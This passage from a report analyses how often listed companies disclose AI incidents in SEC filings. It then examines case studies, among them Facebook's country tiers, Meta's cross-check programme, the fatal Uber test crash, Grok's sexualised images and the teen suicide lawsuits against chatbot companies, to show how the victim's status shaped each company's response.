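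The sample is also concentrated, with Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft accounting for 76% of the incidents. Tesla had warned investors about crashes involving its driver-assistance features before most of its incidents, and it rarely causes harm to public information, so a difference between companies could reflect Tesla's record rather than a general pattern. But among the 13 companies that had both system failures and social system harms, the gap within companies was still 52 percentage points. Alphabet had disclosed the relevant risk before 66% of its system failures and none of its social system harms.

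The size of the gap depends on how finely the researchers divided up the risks. When they used 24 types, companies missed 98% of social system harms and 33% of system failures. With seven broad categories, the shares were 58% and 33%. When the researchers counted a warning about any AI harm as a match, the shares were 33% and 20%. Companies missed a larger share of social system harms each time, but the 98% figure depends on treating a warning about inaccurate answers as different from a warning about damage to public information.

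That distinction seems right, since a wrong answer to one person is a different harm from a decline in the news that everyone relies on. The scheme's division between discrimination and unequal performance is harder to defend. In 2020 researchers found that speech recognition from five companies, including Microsoft, made almost twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers. Microsoft had already warned that AI datasets might "contain biased information", but the incident counts as missed because the scheme puts the warning and the incident in different categories.

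### Language models as coders

Claude Opus 5.5 labelled every incident and passage. Its agreement with a human was 0.92 on 100 incidents and 0.89 on 100 passages, where 1 is perfect agreement. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled a tenth of the incidents again. The two models agreed more closely about the type of risk (0.88–0.90) than about who was harmed (0.76–0.83), so the percentages by victim are somewhat less reliable. Both models are made by Anthropic and may make the same mistakes, so the human checks are more informative than the agreement between the models.

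In 89 of 94 sampled incidents, the matched passages described what had happened, but Opus classified 43 of those passages as general statements. For example, Microsoft's warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as disclosure of the risk that its Bing chatbot would make things up. At Alphabet, only 5 of 27 sampled incidents had a specific passage. A stricter standard would therefore raise the share of incidents that companies missed above 50%.

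### The companies and victims left out

Private companies don't have to file these reports, so the sample leaves out OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. It also leaves out TikTok, Anthropic and X, which had many incidents too. The results therefore provide little information about the risks of ChatGPT, except where a listed company such as Microsoft was also responsible.

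The sample also leaves out most victims of deliberate misuse, such as people deceived by fraudsters and people whose faces appear in fake sexual images. Misuse accounts for 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the matched ones, largely because many reports don't name a company. Harm that journalists overlooked is probably missing as well.

### Why companies now disclose more

The share of incidents that companies missed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026 because companies disclosed more incidents. Disclosed incidents rose from about 20 per quarter in 2021 to about 70 in early 2026, while missed incidents stayed at roughly 25 to 35 per quarter.

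Companies don't seem to have started disclosing risks because of their own failures. The researchers counted 972 cases of a company starting to disclose a type of risk. Of these, 94% came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT, and only 6% came within a year after an incident of the same type at that company. Disclosure of social system harms hardly changed, with 99% missed before 2024 and 96% since.

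Readers don't necessarily learn more about a particular company when companies disclose more. Allmendinger and colleagues cite cybersecurity, where companies' warnings were once associated with later breaches. That link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to warn about cyberattacks whether or not they were especially exposed. The same may be happening with AI. If so, the share of missed incidents is falling partly because lawyers add the same standard wording for every company.

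### What companies write after an incident

Companies told investors about only 33 of the 1,901 AI incidents (1.7%). When they had already disclosed the type of risk involved, they usually left the passage unchanged (45%) or edited it without adding anything about that risk (44%).

In April 2026, hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into resetting the passwords of Instagram accounts. The affected accounts included those of ordinary users, the retailer Sephora and the former Obama White House. In its next quarterly report, Meta added more about the security risks of AI agents but didn't acknowledge this attack.

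Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, found a similar figure using a different method. They took 307 incidents involving 21 listed companies from the AI Incident Database and searched each company's filings for the next 12 months. Companies identified the incident itself in only four cases (1.3%). In three more, they mentioned a related legal matter, though a second coder disagreed with all three classifications.

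In another 278 cases, the filings contained only general language about the same kind of technology or harm, and this language matched both in just 84 of them. The researchers read in full all the relevant filings for 40 of the remaining incidents to check for disclosures the search had missed, and found none.

The few incidents that companies disclosed had mostly led to large losses or legal proceedings. Zillow, a property website, reported about $304 million in charges for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car company. Zillow's loss fell on the company and its shareholders, so investors needed to know about it even if no member of the public was hurt. Companies disclosed none of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content, and none of the 57 involving errors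 by generative AI.

The severity of the harm made no detectable difference to whether companies disclosed an incident to investors. They disclosed 2 of 42 severe incidents, 1 of 50 moderate ones and 4 of 215 limited ones. But with only seven disclosures, the study had a 23% chance of detecting even a threefold difference in disclosure rates between severe and limited incidents, so it can't show that companies ignore severity.

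### How investors react

If investors punished companies for every serious AI failure, financial materiality would cover many harms to other people. There is some evidence that they react. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) examines 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and finds that they reduced the companies' value. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports an average short-term loss of 21%, after adjusting for expected returns, but it covers only five American firms, and one disastrous case could account for most of that average.

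Investors may also react to the risk before anything goes wrong. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, studied share prices over about two weeks around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Shares in companies with poor ratings for environmental, social and governance practices did about 4 percentage points worse than shares in highly rated ones. The effect was strongest for ratings of privacy and data security, and for companies more exposed to AI. The study excludes technology companies. It shows which risks investors feared, but because it measures ratings rather than incidents, it doesn't show how they respond when somebody is hurt.

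According to Allmendinger and colleagues, Tianqi Jiang and three co-authors found in 2026 that share prices react less to an incident if the company had already disclosed the AI risk. Investors may have taken the risk into account earlier, or companies that disclose it may differ in other ways. If disclosure itself causes the smaller drop, companies have a reason to list as many risks as possible, even if the list doesn't help the people at risk.

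None of this shows whether investors care who was harmed. To find out, a researcher would need to compare share price changes after similar failures with different victims, and separate the effect of the victim's identity from that of the expected cost of a lawsuit.

### Why silence doesn't prove a breach

An undisclosed incident doesn't show that a company broke the law. A harm that was terrible for one family may be unimportant to investors in Alphabet, and some database entries are based on unproven allegations. The United States also has no general rule requiring companies to report AI incidents to investors, though it does require them to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material.

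The law also treats silence differently from a misleading warning. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that investors can't sue under the main antifraud rule over silence alone, although the SEC can still take action. But a company may mislead investors if it describes something as a risk that "could" happen when it already has. Facebook paid $100 million in 2019 to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors in this way about the misuse of its users' data, but the penalty was not for the misuse itself.

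Courts have not settled how far this principle goes. The Supreme Court took up a related case against Facebook but dismissed it without a ruling. Few cases have been about AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC's 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation*.

### Should investors' filings cover harm to other people?

One reply to these findings is that securities law exists to protect investors, so leaving harm with no financial consequences out of a filing is consistent with the law's purpose. Including every such harm could make the information investors need harder to find. Victims have other protections, including safety regulators, privacy law and the courts.

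Allmendinger and colleagues answer that those protections often don't produce a public record; reports under the EU AI Act, for instance, will go only to the authorities. They argue that publicity can make companies safer, citing a study in which injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. The mining rule also shows that financial filings can serve people who aren't investors, such as miners.

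Evidence that disclosure would have the same effect on AI is weaker. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles after an accident, and Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. But Allmendinger and colleagues attribute such changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press, not to securities filings.

Reporting based on impact materiality might leave some of the same gaps. A study of European sustainability reports found that companies were less likely to consider harm to affected communities material than harm to workers or consumers. None of the ten topics in the European standards is specifically about AI. If companies decide for themselves which impacts are material, they may continue to overlook people they have no direct relationship with.

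One alternative is to fine companies heavily for the harm. The AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited uses of AI. A risk of that size would probably matter to investors, so existing securities law would require companies to disclose it. But this works only for harms that a regulator can punish, and many social system harms aren't illegal.

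*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) also proposes a specific duty to report AI incidents, modelled on the cybersecurity rule, with SEC guidance on which incidents are material, such as major outages and systematic model failures. Investors would get more detail about events that companies now describe only in general terms. But companies would still report only what matters to investors, so the duty would do little for a bystander whose injury costs the company almost nothing.

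The mining rule may be a better model for disclosing harm to bystanders, because a company could list confirmed injuries and the type of victim without first deciding whether they matter to investors. If these lists appeared in SEC filings, they would still omit the roughly three-quarters of the 9,001 known AI incidents that involved no company that files with the SEC.

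## Cases in which the harmed party's status shaped the response

Leaked documents, oversight rulings and accident investigations sometimes show why a company gave one failure more attention than another, which filings and databases rarely do. Two of the five cases below concern Meta's moderation of posts, where software makes many of the first decisions and therefore many of the mistakes. The other three concern a self-driving car, an image generator and chatbots.

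### Facebook's tiers of countries

At the end of 2019, Facebook (now Meta) staff who worked on preventing harm met to plan how to protect elections in the coming year. The company had sorted the world's countries into tiers, which Platformer's *The tier list* describes using internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed to US authorities.

| Tier | Countries | Protection |
|---|---|---|
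| 0 | Brazil, India, United States | "War rooms" that monitored the network continuously, and alerts to election officials |
| 1 | Germany, Indonesia, Iran, Israel, Italy | Similar, but with fewer resources for enforcing the rules and for alerts outside election periods |
| 2 | 22 others | No war rooms |
| 3 | The rest of the world | Review of election material only if moderators escalated it |

The tiers applied before anything went wrong, so they affected which harms staff noticed more than how staff graded them. In a tier 3 country, a false post about where to vote would get attention from this team only if a moderator passed it on.

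Facebook also ranked countries by their risk of violence, but a high rank didn't guarantee protection. It placed Myanmar, Pakistan and Ethiopia in the highest-risk group in 2020, but had no classifiers (programs that automatically detect a type of post) for misinformation there. It also had none for hate speech in Ethiopia, which was in a civil war. TechCentral's *Facebook ‘knew about but failed’ to police abusive content globally* (2021) reports that employees had warned for years about weak policing of abusive posts in the countries where they could do the most harm.

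The company replied that it ranked countries by danger. Sissons and Isaac, both Facebook directors, wrote in *Our Approach to Maintaining a Safe Online Environment in Countries at Risk* (2021) that staff reviewed the ranking every six months, considering each country's history of conflict, current events and how central Facebook's apps had become there. By October 2021 the company was running hate speech detection in Amharic and Oromo, two of Ethiopia's main languages, so it had filled part of the gap. Meta's *An Update on Our Longstanding Work to Protect People in Ethiopia* (2021) adds that Ethiopia had been in the highest-risk category for two years even though less than 10% of its population used Facebook. That was sensible, because a mob that has read a Facebook post may attack someone who doesn't have an account.

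The top tier also supports the company's explanation. Facebook ranked Brazil and India above Germany and Italy, and a ranking by revenue would probably have reversed that order.

Money had more influence on the protection a country actually got. According to an internal note, building hate speech classifiers and improving enforcement typically took a year after a country became a priority. The note recommended building classifiers for countries with continuing violence and relying on quicker tools elsewhere. Another note, from May 2019, warned that spending on moderators was over budget and said Facebook would automatically close some user reports if few people had seen the post or the problem wasn't severe. The first condition could close a report about a threat that only a few neighbours had read, even though such a threat may be more dangerous than a widely read insult.

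India's place in the top tier didn't protect everyone there. Facebook's researchers examined inflammatory posts linked to the RSS, a Hindu nationalist organisation, and found that many went undetected because the company lacked classifiers for Hindi and Bengali. Staff had not proposed designating the RSS under Facebook's rules "given political sensitivities", as quoted by Platformer. So the response could depend on the power of the people accused as well as the status of the people harmed.

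### Extra review for prominent accounts

Meta's cross-check programme gave some posts another review before Meta removed them. When the Oversight Board, which rules on Meta's moderation decisions, studied the programme, Meta was trying to enforce its rules on about 100 million pieces of content a day. At 99% accuracy, that would mean a million mistakes a day.

Meta guaranteed accounts on special lists a further review when software or a moderator decided that one of their posts broke the rules. The post stayed up while more senior staff looked at it, sometimes in five stages. About 660,000 accounts were on these lists in October 2021, according to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*. For everyone else, an algorithm picked posts that Meta might be removing by mistake, and staff reviewed them if they had time.

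Under the programme, ordinary users could lose posts that broke no rules, and a prominent user's post could harm other people while it waited for review.

Meta had separate severity scales for two kinds of moderation error. One ranked posts by the rule they seemed to break, with hate speech above spam. The other ranked how serious it would be to remove a post by mistake. The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* (2022) found that this second ranking depended partly on how much backlash Meta expected. Meta used the tag "extremely high severity" when a complaint risked reaching the chief executive or chief operating officer. Meta could therefore rank the mistaken removal of the same harmless post as more severe for one person than for another because the first person's complaint was more likely to reach an executive.

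The footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without consent. The Guardian reported that the video stayed online for more than a day and that people viewed it 56 million times on Facebook and Instagram. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog. It told its Oversight Board that it would normally have disabled the account but had only removed the content. Meta later signed a deal with Neymar to stream games on Facebook. The deal doesn't prove that business considerations determined the penalty, but the backlog doesn't explain why the penalty was lighter than normal.

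The United States and Canada produced 42% of the posts reviewed through the lists but had only 9% of Facebook's monthly users. Relative to the number of users, that is about seven times as many reviews as in the rest of the world. Accounts in the two countries made up 20% of listed accounts, so they were about 2.5 times as likely to be listed as accounts elsewhere. Each listed account there also had about three times as many posts reviewed. That may be because accounts in the two countries posted more or because Meta's software flagged them more often, so not all of the gap is evidence of favouritism in making the lists. The comparison is also rough because the lists included Instagram accounts.

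Listed accounts got more review, but not quicker review. Decisions on them took about 12 days on average in the United States and about 17 in Afghanistan and Syria, and one post waited 222 days. Meta said it had ranked the posts that waited longest as low severity.

By contrast, when the algorithm picked an ordinary user's post and nobody reviewed it, Meta removed the post after two to four days. When staff did review such posts, they found that 70–80% broke no rules. Many of the unreviewed posts were probably harmless too, though staff may have first reviewed the posts most likely to have been picked by mistake.

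In *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System*, Clegg (2021) defended Meta's programme by arguing that some mistakes do greater harm. He said the programme protected journalists in conflict zones and activists who documented violence, and that a mistake on a popular page affected everyone who wanted to read it. The Oversight Board accepted part of this argument and agreed that follower numbers could indicate public interest, though they shouldn't be the only criterion. But it found that the programme served business interests more directly than human rights. Meta had a team to make sure all eligible government accounts were on the lists, but no comparable system for finding journalists or human rights defenders. Meta's description of the programme, updated in 2024, still includes high-value advertisers, partly "to protect revenue".

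Meta was slow to disclose cross-check. It first described the program to the Oversight Board in 2021, in answer to a question about Donald Trump's account, and asked for a full review only after The Wall Street Journal published leaked documents. It then fully answered 58 of the Board's 74 questions and declined to share the list of accounts, citing users' privacy.

### What Meta changed in cross-check

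The Board made 32 recommendations. In March 2023 Meta agreed to implement 11 fully and 15 partly, refused five, and said it was still considering one. It accepted a recommendation not to leave the most harmful posts untouched during review. Meta said it already removed some "extremely high severity" content immediately and would look at further options.

Most of Meta's refusals concerned what outsiders could learn. Meta wouldn't mark the accounts of listed politicians and business partners, or tell people who reported a post that it came from a listed account. It argued that doing so would make those accounts targets and encourage people to game the system. Meta also declined to publish how many views rule-breaking posts received while they waited for review, which would have been the most direct measure of harm to other people.

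The Oversight Board later reported that Meta had cleared its backlogs and cut a list of enforcement exemptions by more than half. In late 2024, Meta began to expand its programmes for preventing mistakes to more users. To do this, it moved regional staff to the final stage of review, and it acknowledged that they no longer had the capacity to look regularly for new accounts to protect. Civil society groups could still nominate people. The expansion could help users who were never important enough for a list, but it could also make it harder for a little-known journalist to be added to one.

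After consulting the Oversight Board in March 2025, Meta also invested more in a system that has several reviewers vote on the same post (Turner, 2025, *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). Such a system can correct mistakes without first checking who the user is.

Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes a later pair of cases, in which AI-generated nudes of an Indian and an American public figure appeared on Meta's platforms. Meta removed the image of the American woman. A user reported the image of the Indian woman, but it stayed up after the appeal closed automatically because nobody reviewed it within 48 hours. The Oversight Board overturned Meta's decision to leave it up. Meta told the Board that it had added the American woman's image to a bank of banned images because of press reports, and that there had been no such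 reports about the Indian woman's image. By Meta's account, the immediate difference was publicity, though nationality could have mattered too.

### The pedestrian outside the crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself with a human operator behind the wheel. Herzberg was a bystander who had no connection with Uber and hadn't agreed to take part in a test.

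The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, published its findings in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Press reports on the investigation describe what the car's software did:

1. About 5.6 seconds before the impact, radar detected Herzberg and the software classified her as a vehicle.
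2. It then changed its classification several times, between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.
3. With 1.2 seconds left, it identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path. By then it was too late to brake safely.
4. The software also had a built-in delay of one second before braking, to let it plan another path or let the operator take over.

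Investigators found that the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. According to their report, quoted in Fortune (2019), the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". In effect, whether the software recognised someone as a pedestrian depended partly on whether they were crossing legally.

Uber's engineers may have pictured pedestrians crossing only at crosswalks. Nothing in these findings shows that anyone at the company considered jaywalkers' safety and decided that their deaths mattered less. The result for Herzberg was the same, but the remedy is different. Uber needed a test that included people who cross outside crosswalks, since a fairer severity scale wouldn't have helped her.

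According to Entrepreneur, the investigators also found at least two other cases in which Uber's test cars may have failed to identify hazards on the road. These were warning signs, but how Uber graded them is unknown, so they don't show whether it underrated a danger it knew about.

The main rival explanation is that the operator wasn't watching the road. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that police determined she had been streaming an episode of *The Voice*. An attentive driver might well have stopped. Volvo had fitted the car with its own emergency braking, but NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that it wasn't active at the time of the crash. These failures explain why nothing corrected the software's mistake, but not why the software made it.

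After the crash, Herzberg's status doesn't seem to have made the case a lower priority. A federal agency investigated for more than a year and published its findings, and Uber expressed regret, removed the braking delay and changed its software extensively. Legal accountability was weaker. Streetsblog USA (2019), which campaigns for safer streets, reports that prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber and that the company quickly settled. It also objected to the investigators' use of the word "jaywalking", marking it "[sic]" when quoting them. The objection has some force, because the word directs attention to what the victim did wrong, and several headlines about the software's flaws used it too.

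### Sexualised images made with Grok

In January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real women and children. Many of those pictured had presumably never used Grok. It was built into Musk's social network, X, so users could also share the images there. When journalists first asked about the problem, the only reply was "legacy media lies", according to the Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026).

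By the middle of the month, some governments had issued warnings or bans, and on 14 January California announced an investigation. The same day, X announced three restrictions:

| Restriction | Who it applied to |
|---|---|
| No editing of photos to show real people in revealing clothing | All users, everywhere |
| No image creation or editing through the Grok account on X without a paid subscription | Free users |
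| No generation of images of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing | Users in places where such images are illegal |

According to X's statement, quoted by DW, the editing ban applies to everyone, and only the restriction on generating new images varies by jurisdiction. Some press reports instead described the editing ban as applying only where the images were illegal.

The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still edit images with Grok on the afternoon after the announcement, despite the restriction to subscribers. This doesn't show that those users could still undress people in images.

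A geoblock normally depends on the location of the person using the tool. If a man in a country without a ban on such images asks Grok for one of a woman whose country bans them, the block wouldn't stop him, and the image could still spread among people she knows. Blocking requests based on where the victim lives would be difficult because Grok often couldn't identify her, but a worldwide ban would avoid the problem.

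X could reply that companies routinely follow local law, that some pictures of people in swimwear are harmless, and that a global ban would let the strictest country decide for everyone. This argument is reasonable for a celebrity's beach photo but weaker for a fake image whose subject never consented. *X’s Grok restrictions ‘a smokescreen’* (Law Society of Ireland, 2026) reports that the Dublin Rape Crisis Centre called the restrictions "not enough".

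X argued that limiting the tools to paying subscribers would help it hold abusers accountable, Cyber Daily reports. A payment record can help identify someone. But the rule also kept the tools available to the people who brought in revenue, and it did not protect victims whose abusers were willing to pay.

No public record shows what severity grade xAI or X gave the problem. The changes came after governments acted, which suggests that legal exposure mattered. But press coverage was growing at the same time, and engineers need time to build restrictions, so the timing alone doesn't show why the changes came when they did. The geoblock is better evidence that legal exposure mattered, because X itself tied that restriction to legality.

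### Teenagers who talked to chatbots

Two families sued after their teenage sons died by suicide. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT.

Accounts differ on what the companies knew. The Raines' complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened. OpenAI denies responsibility and has told the court that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If the family is right, the software detected the danger, but nothing required a person to handle the flags as an incident.

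OpenAI then made age an explicit part of its priorities. In September 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that for teenagers the company would put safety ahead of privacy and freedom. ChatGPT could help an adult write fiction about suicide, for example, but shouldn't do so for a teenager. OpenAI introduced parental controls that month and in January 2026 began estimating ages to apply stricter settings to users who were probably under 18. Character.AI went further and ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025.

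In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed the start-up's technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle lawsuits by several families, including Setzer's mother. The Raines' case was still open then. A settlement avoids a trial, so no court publicly determines what the company knew and when.

The stricter rules fit the earlier point that the same output can do more harm to a child. They also set a sharp age cutoff, so a distressed 19-year-old may need the same protection as a 17-year-old but get the adult settings, while a 17-year-old who used the chats harmlessly loses access to them.

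Character.AI ended the open-ended chats 21 months after Setzer's death and 13 months after his mother sued. Teenagers' vulnerability doesn't explain this timing on its own, because they were no more vulnerable at the end of that period than at the beginning. By then, however, the company faced more lawsuits, more press coverage and attention from regulators. It may also have learned of the deaths late and needed time to test weaker safeguards first. Most likely, the victims' age made the lawsuits and coverage more powerful, and that pressure led the company to give the problem higher priority.

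### Four pressures that can conflict

| Case | What seems to have raised the response | What seems to have lowered or delayed it | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country tiers | Risk of violence, large elections | Cost of covering more languages | The company had to start where the danger was greatest |
| Cross-check | Access to executives, revenue, fame | Being an ordinary user, or the target of a famous one | Mistakes on popular accounts affect more readers |
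| Tempe | A death, a federal investigation | Crossing outside a crosswalk, at the design stage | An inattentive operator |
| Grok | Bans, an investigation, press coverage | Weak laws where the user was | Companies must follow different laws |
| Teenagers | Age, lawsuits, press coverage | Time until the deaths became public | The companies needed time to build safeguards |

Neymar's fame helped protect a harmful post at the expense of the person in the images, while press coverage of a fake nude of an American public figure helped Meta remove the image. A severity scale with a line for "high-profile" incidents would treat these cases alike, although the prominent person caused the harm in the first and suffered it in the second.

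Legal exposure can also help or hurt the same kind of victim, depending on the country. It probably got women some protection from Grok where laws are strict, while weaker exposure elsewhere gave X a reason to do less. Earning revenue conflicts more directly with protecting vulnerable users. Character.AI stopped offering teenagers its main product, even though they are valuable to a chatbot company as future customers. So companies don't always put revenue first, at least once lawsuits have made it expensive to keep a product as it is.

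These cases can show that a mechanism exists, since one well-documented example is enough for that. Meta attached its highest severity tag to complaints that might reach its top executives, and Uber's software treated pedestrians differently depending on where they crossed. But learning how common such mechanisms are requires a count of ordinary incidents, and the few responses recorded in public databases are too patchy to provide one.

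Scandals are also a biased sample. The first two cases became public largely through a single whistleblower, and the others through deaths, lawsuits or images that anyone on X could see. A company that graded every victim's injury fairly would give journalists little to write about, and one that quietly ignored people with no lawyer or press contact might not appear either. Because all five cases became famous, comparing them can't show how much publicity changed the response without similar failures that went unpublicized.

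Meta could supply part of that comparison for its cross-check program. The Oversight Board asked it to report decision times by country and type of account. Meta agreed to work towards an annual report but wouldn't commit to including any particular figures.
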